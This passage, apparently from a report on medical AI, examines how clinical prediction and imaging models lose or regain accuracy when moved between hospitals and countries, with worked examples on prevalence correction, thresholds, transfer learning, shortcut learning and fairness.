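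The 11 missing inputs cannot explain the whole drop, because the British sites did without them too and still had AUROCs of about 0.8. But their absence may have mattered more in Vietnam. Counts of different white blood cells can help distinguish viral from bacterial infections, which the model had to do much more often in an infectious disease hospital.

Data errors are another possibility. The lowest haemoglobin value in the Vietnamese data was 11 grams per litre, less than a tenth of a normal level. Someone may have entered the value in grams per decilitre, which would make the true figure 110 grams per litre, only mildly low. The highest white blood cell count was also extreme, but some of the patients had lymphoma, which can cause such values. Yang and colleagues kept these records because a model in use would have to handle them.

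A few bad entries could not have caused the failure. Errors that made patients' scores random would have had to affect about half of all patients or more to lower the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.577. Wrong diagnoses are also an unlikely explanation. The Hanoi hospital had identified some cases from rapid tests or doctors' notes, but when the researchers kept only patients with a PCR result, the AUROC was still only 0.492.

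The comparison also mixes differences in place with differences in time. The British tests ended in March 2021, while the Vietnamese records run to the end of 2022, and by then vaccines and new variants had changed the disease. The populations also differed in ethnicity, but the researchers lacked the data to check whether this affected the results.

The study therefore cannot show that the model failed because Vietnam is poorer than Britain. Hospital type changed along with national income, and either could have caused much of the drop. The missing blood tests and hurried breath counts point to a shortage of resources, but the competing infections come from the hospitals' speciality. Testing the model in a general hospital in Vietnam, or among British intensive care patients with serious infections, would help to separate the two explanations, but the researchers did neither.

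### Correcting for prevalence

The simplest repair assumes that only prevalence has changed. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of having the disease are

P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)].

The first factor on the right is how much more common the patient's results are among people with the disease than among people without it. Under pure label shift this factor stays the same. Only the second factor, the odds of disease in the whole population, changes. So

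new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

The first section gave the result for a patient with a predicted risk of 10% when prevalence rises from 5%, as in the training data, to 74.7%, as in Ho Chi Minh City. The steps are:

- The old prevalence odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053.
- The new prevalence odds are 0.747 / 0.253 = 2.95, which is about 56 times as high.
- The patient's old odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111, so the new odds are 0.111 × 56 = 6.2.
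- Odds of 6.2 correspond to a risk of 6.2 / 7.2, or about 86%.

In Hanoi, where prevalence was 65.4%, the multiplier is about 36 and the same patient's risk becomes 80%. To make this correction, a hospital needs only the prevalence in the training data and a reasonable estimate of its own prevalence, without access to the model's parameters or the training data itself. The correction is the same as recalibrating the model with a slope of 1.

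The correction would have given poor results in Vietnam because more than prevalence had changed. In Hanoi, it would have turned predicted risks of 1% and 10% into 27% and 80%. But the model's AUROC there was 0.515, so patients with higher scores were hardly more likely to be infected than those with lower ones. A better estimate for almost every patient would have been about 65%, the share of patients who were infected.

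Like other recalibration, the correction also leaves patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot improve AUROC.

### Choosing a new threshold

A new threshold also leaves the order unchanged. It only changes how far down the ranked list the hospital flags patients. If the ranking is no better than chance, sensitivity and specificity add up to about 100% at any threshold, so raising one lowers the other by about the same amount. The sum was 105% in Ho Chi Minh City and 99% in Hanoi.

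When a model still ranks patients well, changing its threshold can help a lot. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, moved COVID-19 models between the same four British hospital groups. In Birmingham, models from the other sites had an average AUROC of 0.860 but detected only 71.0% of cases, below the 85% target. Choosing a threshold from local data raised the share of cases detected to 88.3% without changing the AUROC.

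Setting the threshold requires data from local patients with known diagnoses. A hospital with these data could also check the model's specificity before using it, which would have revealed the problem in Vietnam immediately.

### Filling in missing inputs from British patients

Yang and colleagues also tried to supply the 11 inputs that the Vietnamese records lacked. For each Vietnamese patient, they found the British patients who were most similar on the 14 shared inputs. They then combined those patients' values for each missing input using a method called GATS (Geometrically-Aggregated Training Samples). If the similar patients have values z₁ to z_k, the filled-in value is

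w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_k z_k,

where the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. The result is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of the British values. The British patients used for this were not in the model's training set.

With the filled-in inputs, the British model's AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.590 in Ho Chi Minh City and from 0.515 to 0.522 in Hanoi. Only the first gain was statistically significant. Specificity improved to 46.5% in Ho Chi Minh City and 35.3% in Hanoi, but sensitivity fell to about 66% at both hospitals. Much of the change therefore came from trading sensitivity for specificity.

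Large gains would have been surprising, because the method adds no new measurements of the Vietnamese patient. Suppose a man in Hanoi has bacterial pneumonia, and the British patients who most resemble him on the 14 inputs have COVID-19. The method gives him white blood cell counts typical of COVID-19, which may make the model more confident in the wrong diagnosis. His own counts might have shown the bacterial infection.

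Filled-in values can also make a dataset look more complete than it is. Doctors would need to know that a patient's C-reactive protein had been estimated from British patients' data, especially if the figure appeared next to measured results. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can introduce bias but still consider it promising for hospitals with missing data.

Using fewer inputs may be safer if the hospital cannot adapt the model. *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score* (2025) tested a model for emergency patients on American records. Before local training, a version that used only vital signs had AUROCs of 0.815 to 0.905 for four outcomes, compared with 0.759 to 0.872 for the full version. After the researchers tuned both versions on 1% of the American data, the full version was better for three of the four outcomes. Extra inputs seem to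 help once a model has learned how they relate to outcomes in the new hospital.

### Transfer learning and local training

Unlike the prevalence correction, transfer learning can change how a model ranks patients. Yang and colleagues took the neural network trained in Oxford and continued training it on the earliest 20% of patients from one Vietnamese hospital, about 364 in Ho Chi Minh City or 322 in Hanoi. They used another 20% to choose a threshold, then tested the model on that hospital's remaining patients and on patients from the other hospital.

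For comparison, they also trained new networks from scratch on the same small groups. The table gives the AUROC of each version using the 14 shared inputs.

| Model | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| British model tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| British model tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Trained only in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
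| Trained only in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |

Every version trained on data from Vietnamese patients did better than the unchanged model. The improvement is slightly larger than the table shows, because the unchanged model's AUROC was only 0.562 and 0.489 on the later patients used to test the local versions.

The British training data were less valuable than the local data. In Ho Chi Minh City, a model trained on a few hundred local patients scored 0.664, and starting from the British model added 0.043. In Hanoi, the locally trained model scored 0.662 and the tuned British model 0.650, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Transfer learning did help when researchers moved a model from one Vietnamese hospital to the other, particularly from Hanoi to Ho Chi Minh City.

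The model tuned in Ho Chi Minh City did about as well in Hanoi as the model tuned in Hanoi. This suggests that much of what it learned, such as how to recognise COVID-19 among patients with other serious infections, applied to both specialist hospitals. The result fits the view that case mix was a large part of the original problem.

In the 2022 British study, transfer learning raised average AUROC by only 0.007 to 0.020 compared with using a model unchanged. The British hospitals were much more alike, so there was less to correct. According to the study, transfer learning can also make a model forget what it learned from earlier data. Continued pretraining carries the same risk for language models, but forgetting matters little to a hospital that will use the tuned model only on its own patients.

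Whether a hospital does better to import a model or build its own depends on how much local data it has. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) studied this with intensive care records from Europe and the United States. Imported models were useful where there was little or no local data. Simple or moderately complex local models tended to be better with small to medium datasets, and complex local models were better only with large ones. Simpler models also kept more of their accuracy when moved. In a nursing home study, *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* (2026), adapting an imported model recovered much of its lost accuracy, though the extent varied with the amount of local data.

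### Training on British and Vietnamese patients together

The companion study instead trained models on patients from both countries at once. It used 1,092 patients from Ho Chi Minh City and more than 41,000 from Britain. Its 19 inputs included the separate white blood cell counts that the other study had treated as unavailable.

On 364 further patients from Ho Chi Minh City, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.836, close to its 0.859 to 0.909 at the British sites. The neural network reached only 0.723. COVID-19 was therefore easier to tell from other illnesses at this hospital than the earlier results might suggest.

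The cause of the difference is unclear. The joint study had three times as many local training patients as the transfer learning experiment, and better blood count data. It also split the Vietnamese patients at random, so training and test patients came from the same period. The transfer learning study tested on later patients, which is harder. The extra inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because the neural network also had them and did little better than the tuned British model.

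XGBoost may have been better at learning separate rules for the Vietnamese hospital. Only 2.6% of the training patients came from that hospital, so a network that learned one set of rules for everyone would mostly fit the British patients. When the researchers changed the network's training to reduce differences between hospitals, its AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City rose to between 0.757 and 0.781.

They also tried leaving out the inputs that differed most between the countries. Removing temperature raised the network's AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City from 0.723 to 0.768, but removing respiratory rate lowered it to 0.694. Respiratory rate still carried useful information despite its shift, so a large shift alone is not a good reason to remove an input.

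The joint XGBoost model still needed a new threshold. Its specificity in Ho Chi Minh City was only 15.9%, about as low as the original British model's, because the researchers had set one threshold for all hospitals. Its sensitivity was 98.9%, and it ranked infected patients above uninfected ones well, so a higher threshold could have cleared many more uninfected patients while missing relatively few cases.

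Combining data from several hospitals can help even within one country. Singh and colleagues pooled hospitals by American region to train models, then tested each model in the other regions. The middle half of the calibration slopes ran from 0.904 to 1.018, much closer to the ideal of 1 than the slopes of models trained at single hospitals. The regional models also had about three times as many training patients, which probably explains some of the improvement.

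### Whether the adapted models are good enough

The tuned British model was much better than the original, but it would still have been a poor guide to who had COVID-19. In Ho Chi Minh City, the tuned versions had specificities of 38.6% to 41.8%. Suppose such a model has a specificity of 40% and reaches the target sensitivity of 85%, and the hospital uses it on 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 74.7%:

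| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With COVID-19 | 635 | 112 |
| Without COVID-19 | 152 | 101 |

A flag would raise the chance of COVID-19 from 75% to 81%, which would rarely change what a doctor does. More than half of the unflagged patients would still have the disease, so moving them to a ward for uninfected patients would be dangerous.

At best, the hospital could use the scores to decide whose PCR test to process first. Even this might have little value, because Yang and colleagues note that doctors in Vietnam usually know the diagnosis by the time a patient enters intensive care. They suggest using the model earlier, when patients first arrive, with a doctor typing in the 14 values by hand. But new arrivals would be a broader group with a different case mix, so the hospital would have to test the model again.

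The joint XGBoost model is a stronger candidate, but the researchers tested it on only 364 patients from one Vietnamese hospital, about 92 of whom did not have COVID-19. Before relying on it, a hospital would want results for later patients, with a threshold chosen locally.

The original model's results in Britain also call for some caution. Yang and colleagues stress that patients it cleared were very unlikely to be infected, with negative predictive values above 94%. Low prevalence made this easy to achieve. In Birmingham, 95.7% of patients did not have COVID-19, so a program that cleared everyone would also have had a negative predictive value of 95.7%.

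### Other models moved between countries

Few other studies have tested moving a model from a rich country to a poor one. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* (2026), a review of models that predict deaths around birth, found that 69.6% of studies used European or North American data and that tests on distant populations were rare. According to Hayfron-Benjamin, Quartey-Papafio and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of intensive care unit predictive scoring systems in West Africans*, nobody had validated even the long-established standard intensive care scores in West African patients.

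The largest comparable test gave more encouraging results for ranking. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* (Damen, Arshi and colleagues, 2024) used World Health Organization records of 11,338 COVID-19 patients from India and eight African countries. A British model that uses age, blood oxygen, respiratory rate and smoking to predict death had an AUROC of 0.81 for these patients, higher than the 0.73 in its original study. One possible reason is that the new patients varied more in age and severity, which makes ranking easier.

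The model's predicted risks were less reliable. Overall, 74 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted, but in a new country the figure could plausibly be between 10 and 570. A hospital could use the model to rank patients by risk, but it would have to recalibrate the model before trusting the predicted risks themselves.

The prevalence correction would have removed only part of the error in a Chinese model from the same study. The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but predicted fewer than a quarter of the deaths that occurred. About 4% of its original patients had died, compared with about 11% in the new data, so the correction would have multiplied the predicted odds of death by about 3. The model's calibration intercept of 1.95 implies that the uncorrected odds were about 7 times too low.

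Damen and colleagues began with 144 models and discarded 94 because the records lacked an input the model needed, such as a scan or blood test, or had it for fewer than a fifth of patients. Other exclusions left only four models. The encouraging AUROCs therefore come from models simple enough to run in these hospitals, and are weak evidence of how well models that need more tests would perform.

Simple inputs also helped a score that predicts hospital deaths from seven facts about an intensive care patient, including age, blood pressure and whether the patient needs breathing support. Tracy, Fazla and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use*, tested a version adjusted for Brazilian patients, using records from 2023 in most countries:

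| Location | AUROC | Deaths per 100 predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.80 | 83 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 0.79 | 42 |
| Uruguay | 0.79 | 112 |
| Finland | 0.78 | 50 |
| Netherlands | 0.76 | 49 |
| Nepal | 0.75 | 91 |
| India | 0.66 | 113 |

The ranking was weakest in India, but the predicted number of deaths was furthest from the truth in the rich countries. A model can therefore also be badly calibrated after a move to better-resourced hospitals. Better care may explain some of the error, and planned surgery probably explains some too. Patients recovering from planned operations made up 38% of admissions in Australia and New Zealand and 18% in Brazil, and the score's developers had not validated it for these patients.

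Models moved between low-resource settings have had mixed results. *Validation of a risk-prediction model for pediatric post-discharge mortality* (2025) tested five Ugandan models at two hospitals in Rwanda. The models predict which children will die after leaving hospital, and their AUROCs of 0.706 to 0.738 were only 1.1% to 7.7% lower than in Uganda. These estimates are imprecise because there were just 58 deaths. In contrast, *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms* (2025) found that models for diagnosing epilepsy did poorly in regions missing from their training data.

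A model with a low AUROC in a new country may not have been much better in the countries it was trained on. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) tested models for predicting childhood anaemia on countries left out of their training. AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.69, but this was a modest drop from tests within the same country, where the models were not very good either.

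A model's performance can also collapse in a well-resourced hospital. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) reports that an American model for predicting deaths in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.489 on records from Amsterdam, slightly worse than chance. After local adaptation, its AUROCs across the databases tested were between 0.955 and 0.986. Another model had previously scored about 0.87 on the same Dutch database without adaptation, so it was possible to rank these patients by risk. The low score more likely came from a mismatch between the American model and the way Amsterdam recorded its data.

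Adaptation does not always work so well. Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, moved a model that predicts blood pressure from hospital records to eICU, a large American database. Its R², the share of variation in blood pressure that it explained, fell from 0.248 to −0.024, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. The researchers tried reweighting, a correction for covariate shift that gives a training patient with inputs x the weight

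w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

so that patients who are more typical of the new hospitals count for more. R² after reweighting was −0.141. The best recalibration raised it to just 0.024. Reweighting can correct the mix of patients, but it still assumes that the same inputs mean the same thing in both places. If they don't, a hospital needs to retrain the model on its own patients' outcomes.

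## Imaging models in new clinics, and a review of 171 studies

An imaging model's input is a picture, so that input can't be missing a blood test, as the British COVID-19 model's was in Vietnam. But a medical image contains information unrelated to the patient's illness. Its brightness, sharpness and grain depend on the scanner, the software that stores it and the person who took it. Many X-rays also show printed text or metal markers. A neural network can learn to use any of these details that help it predict the right answer in training, which researchers call shortcut learning. A shortcut fails at a hospital where the detail and the disease no longer occur together.

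### Predicting pneumonia from the hospital

The best-known example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of providers in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

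The researchers trained neural networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on other patients. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the mixed test, but at each hospital it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital. It had learned to give Mount Sinai patients higher scores, which helps only when a test compares patients from different hospitals.

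The effect is large because about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If someone picks one X-ray of each kind at random and guesses that the one from Mount Sinai shows pneumonia, the guess is right for 73% of pairs and wrong for 2%. In the other 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, so the person has to guess at random. That gives an AUROC of about 0.86 without looking at the images. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked the test patients by hospital alone.

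They then tested the explanation by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia prevalence was always 5% overall, but its division between the hospitals varied:

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals mixed | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
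| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict the disease, the network did equally well on the mixed test and in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive of the disease, the network did better on the mixed test and worse in Indiana.

A network trained to recognise where an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left or right, which differed between hospitals. Cropping out the marker would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

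Shortcuts can also arise within one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could predict pneumonia partly from which machine took the image. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

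The type of machine can also indicate how ill a patient is. Mount Sinai took most of its X-rays with portable machines because the patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A model could learn to associate portable X-rays with severe illness, which would cause errors in a clinic that uses a portable machine for everyone. Treatment can cause the same kind of error. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which shows up on an X-ray. A model that learns to detect the tube may miss untreated patients.

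The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana than either of the other networks, so combining data may still have helped. Some of the difference in prevalence came from labelling, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

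### Fetal ultrasound from Spain to five African countries

Ultrasound images depend heavily on how the operator holds and angles the probe. Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, studied a model that classifies images as showing the fetus's abdomen, brain, thigh bone, chest or something else. Such a model could help staff capture the views needed to check a pregnancy, but it does not make diagnoses.

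Researchers trained the model on images from 1,792 women in Barcelona. In Denmark, its average AUROC was above 0.95 without adaptation when it had trained on more than 500 images. They then tested it on images from about 25 women each in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. It reached 0.979 in Algeria, where staff followed a similar procedure to the European hospitals. Results in the other four countries were lower and less consistent.

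The researchers retrained the last four layers of the network on images from up to half of the women from each country, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained models without any Spanish images.

| Country | Ultrasound machine | AUROC, local images only | AUROC, Spanish model after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | GE Voluson S8 | 0.903 | 0.998 |
| Egypt | GE Voluson P8 | 0.908 | 0.988 |
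| Malawi | Mindray DC-N2 | 0.933 | 0.992 |
| Ghana | Edan DUS 60 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Uganda | Siemens Acuson X600 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

Images from only four to six local women were enough for the best performance. Tuning also worked better than training on Spanish and African images together, which took eight times as long and gave less stable results. The Spanish images helped more than the British patients' records had in Vietnam, probably because a dozen women provide too few images to train a network well. It probably also helped that a thigh bone looks much the same in any country, whereas the British and Vietnamese hospitals had very different case mixes.

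These near-perfect scores come from tests on about a dozen women per country. The task was easier in Ghana and Uganda, where the collections contained no chest images. Staff had also excluded images with visible defects, which a clinic would have to handle.

The tuning may have created a shortcut of its own. None of the African collections included images from the "something else" category, so the researchers filled it with Spanish ones. A model could then learn that images that look like they came from the local machine never belong in that category. This would raise its score on the African test images, but a working clinic produces many images outside the four standard views, and the model might mislabel them.

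### Eye screening in Zambia and India

Diabetes can damage the retina at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. Screening programmes photograph the retina and send patients with serious damage, known as referable disease, to a specialist.

A model from Singapore gave one of the most encouraging results for a move to a poorer country when Bellemo and colleagues tested it in 2019 on people with diabetes in Zambia. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.973 for referable disease and detected 99.4% of sight-threatening cases. The high AUROC shows that the model, unlike the British one in Vietnam, could also tell diseased eyes from healthy ones.

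Another system from Singapore did much worse in India. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a product trained on hospital photographs, which experts took with table-top cameras after using drops to widen the patients' pupils. In India, field workers went from house to house and photographed 20,489 eyes with handheld cameras and no drops. The system identified only 62.7% of the eyes with referable disease, and fewer than a third of the eyes it flagged as referable had such disease. It also accepted about a third of the photographs that were too poor to grade.

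The handheld photographs contained enough information for a model to do better. In *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images*, a model trained on such photographs from 20 sites in India had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0%. This was an internal validation, so performance at a new site could be worse. The result still suggests that the Singapore system failed at least partly because it was trained on a different kind of photograph.

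The two Singapore results are compatible, even though both tests took place in poorer countries, because the camera, the operator and the use of eye drops can affect an imaging model's performance more than national income does. A clinic can learn more from a test with its own type of camera than from one in a similar country with a different camera.

### Rejected photographs and the work of a clinic

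Google's eye-screening project shows that a model can do well in tests and still run into problems afterwards. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) reports that Google's 2016 model, trained on more than 128,000 photographs, had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93% in two test sets. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared deep learning with human graders in a nationwide screening programme in Thailand.

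The project then moved into clinics in Thailand and India, and by 2023 it had screened more than 200,000 people. Krones, Walker and colleagues (2024) report in *From theoretical models to practical deployment* that using the software in real clinics revealed difficulties with data quality, fitting the software into existing work and monitoring it after deployment. The project included an observational study of how the software affected the clinics and what affected the software's performance.

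Bright light makes the pupil smaller, so a nurse who photographs eyes without dilating drops in a bright room may get dark images. If the software rejects an image, the nurse has to take another or refer the patient without a result from the software. An unreliable internet connection can also delay results if the software runs on a remote computer.

Rejected images can create more work than the model's errors. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Chinese study of 47,000 patients, of whom 40,665 had gradable photographs. That leaves more than 13% without a usable result. The model's sensitivity was 83.3% and its specificity 92.5%. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with the same rates, that 10% of them have referable disease, and that it refers everyone whose photographs are unusable:

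| Reason for referral | Patients |
|---|---|
| Correctly flagged by the model | 72 |
| Wrongly flagged by the model | 58 |
| Unusable photographs | 135 |

Half of the referrals would come from unusable photographs. A hospital with one eye specialist might benefit more from better lighting and training for photographers than from a slightly more accurate model. But rejecting poor photographs is safer than grading them. *Impact of artificial intelligence and digital technology-based diagnostic tools* reports that software used with a cheap handheld camera in Malawi could identify photographs too poor to grade reliably.

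A model that runs on the device doesn't need an internet connection. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested an offline, smartphone-based camera in a general outpatient department in Monrovia, Liberia (*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*).

According to the Croatian review, most studies of eye-screening models have measured accuracy, not whether fewer patients lose their sight. A correct result helps only if the patient then gets treatment. In Rwanda, AI gave results immediately, so staff could advise patients before they left, which appears to have made patients more likely to follow up on a referral.

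### Tuberculosis software and its local threshold

Many poorer countries already use software that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The software gives each X-ray a score, and staff ask anyone whose score is above a threshold for a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the bacterium. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommends such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 or older, although it rates the certainty of the evidence as low. In a 2025 policy statement, the WHO found that six products met its standards. The WHO has not set a universal threshold and advises programmes to choose their own.

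In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025), Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues evaluated a product called qXR on 52,835 people in Uganda. Many had no symptoms, because the teams also recruited passers-by and visitors to health centres. qXR gives a score from 0 to 1, and the manufacturer recommends a threshold of 0.5.

| Threshold | People above it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
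|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 79.1% | 94.8% |
| 0.1 | 16.9% | 89.9% | 83.6% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would find about 11 more of every 100 people with tuberculosis, but staff would have to test three times as many people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many laboratory machines the programme has and what else it could do with the money.

The sensitivities are uncertain because the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1 did not have a sputum test. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them, or about 44 people, would have tested positive, based on another Ugandan study that tested everyone. Tests on people with higher scores found 382 cases, so under this assumption a threshold of 0.1 would catch about 382 of 426 cases, or 90%. If the true share were 0.3%, the software would have missed about 132 cases, and its sensitivity would be about 74%.

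The same score can also mean a different risk for different people. The table shows the scores at which 2% of people would test positive:

| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 or older | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 or older | 0.89 |

Tuberculosis was about four times as common in men as in women. Older people were nearly three times as likely as younger ones to have a score of at least 0.1, probably because they more often had other lung conditions. A threshold can therefore become unsuitable when a programme moves to an area with a different mix of people, even if the software reads X-rays equally well. Setting separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity, and the gain was barely statistically significant.

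A tuberculosis screening programme in Manila chose its threshold for flagging X-rays mainly by how many samples the laboratory could process. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how Médecins Sans Frontières introduced CAD4TB, software that scores X-rays from 0 to 100. The mobile team could screen up to 87 people a day, but the laboratory could test only 30 samples a day from people the software flagged, so it could flag at most about 35% of those screened.

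Radiologists had also referred 35% previously. The team ran the software on 641 old X-rays and found that a threshold of 27 would match this rate, but they started at 25 to avoid missing cases. The team raised the threshold to 28 after two weeks and to 32 about eight months later.

| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Confirmed cases, as share of people screened |
|---|---|---|---|
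| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 2.3% |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 4.9% |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 4.2% |

The last increase in the threshold reduced referrals from 326 to 247 per 1,000 people screened, while confirmed cases fell from 49 to 42. The higher threshold may have missed some of those seven cases, but the programme was also screening different people by then. The first increase had little statistical basis, because at a threshold of 25 the software had referred 33 of 88 people, only two or three more than the limit allowed.

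This approach is practical for a clinic without a research team, but matching the radiologists' referral rate does not guarantee that the software refers the right people. A full WHO-style calibration study would test people on both sides of the threshold, but would take more money and staff. Scores can change between versions of the same product, so a software update may require a new threshold.

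### Why fairness corrections may not travel

Models can also learn shortcuts based on age, sex or race, and a developer may correct the resulting differences in accuracy before releasing a model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues investigated whether such corrections last when a model is used in a new clinic, in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023). The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2024.

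The researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection of chest X-rays, to identify an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any abnormality. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients a model misses. Standard models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models whose internal representations contained more information about a patient's age, sex or race tended to have larger gaps.

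Several methods for reducing gaps between patient groups worked well on new patients from the same collection. Some gave more weight to small groups in training. Another trained a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's internal numbers, and penalised the model whenever the prediction was right, so that it learned to discard information about the group. For enlarged hearts, these methods could close a gap of 20 points between old and young patients with little loss of AUROC.

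The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC on the original data usually had a high AUROC elsewhere too. Fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another 3, the relationship was positive but weak. Fairness carried over reasonably well in the other 8, so correcting a model's fairness on the original data can still help elsewhere.

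A simple equation explains how a fair model can become unfair:

gap in new hospital = gap in old hospital + rise in women's error rate − rise in men's error rate

One model, trained on X-rays from Stanford, wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate, with a gap (women minus men) of −0.1 points. On MIMIC-CXR, the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the gap became 3.2 points. (The rounded figures add up to 3.0.) A correction made at the old hospital can remove only the original gap. The changes in each group's error rate depend on how the new hospital's patients, scanners and diagnoses differ, and these differences may affect one group more than another. The skin model moved from the United States to Colombia shows the same pattern.

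Choosing the model that retained the least information about patients' groups gave smaller gaps between groups on data from elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. The evidence for this is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for one such comparison across 42 settings, but a rank test on 42 pairs of results cannot produce a value that small. They probably applied the test to repeated resamples of the same results, which exaggerates certainty. Removing information about a characteristic can also do harm when the characteristic affects the disease itself, as sex does in breast cancer. For detecting X-rays with no abnormality, fairer models had larger differences in calibration between groups. A hospital therefore needs to measure both errors and calibration for each group of its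 own patients.

### The review by Chen, Li and Lin

These studies all follow particular products or models, but Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, looked for a general pattern among models that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. Software sorted 296,499 articles and found 510 suitable studies. They excluded 339 that lacked details about patients or performance, which left 171 studies with 209,772 patients. Most of the models used medical images or other diagnostic recordings.

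No study came from a low-income country. Of the 164 studies that reported where their patients lived, 62.2% came from high-income countries, 32.9% from upper-middle-income countries and 4.9%, or about eight studies, from lower-middle-income countries. China and the United States together supplied nearly half. The review covers only published studies, so it may have missed some models used in poor countries.

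The researchers compared the accuracy of the models with that of clinicians who had assessed the same cases:

| Studies | AI | Clinicians | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.7% | 77.8% | < .001 |
| Where the model was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% | < .001 |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% | .45 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | .48 |

AI had an advantage of 5.6 points where it was developed and a disadvantage of 2.2 points elsewhere. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI was beneficial only in familiar settings. This fits the other evidence on transfers, but several features of the review make the conclusion less certain.

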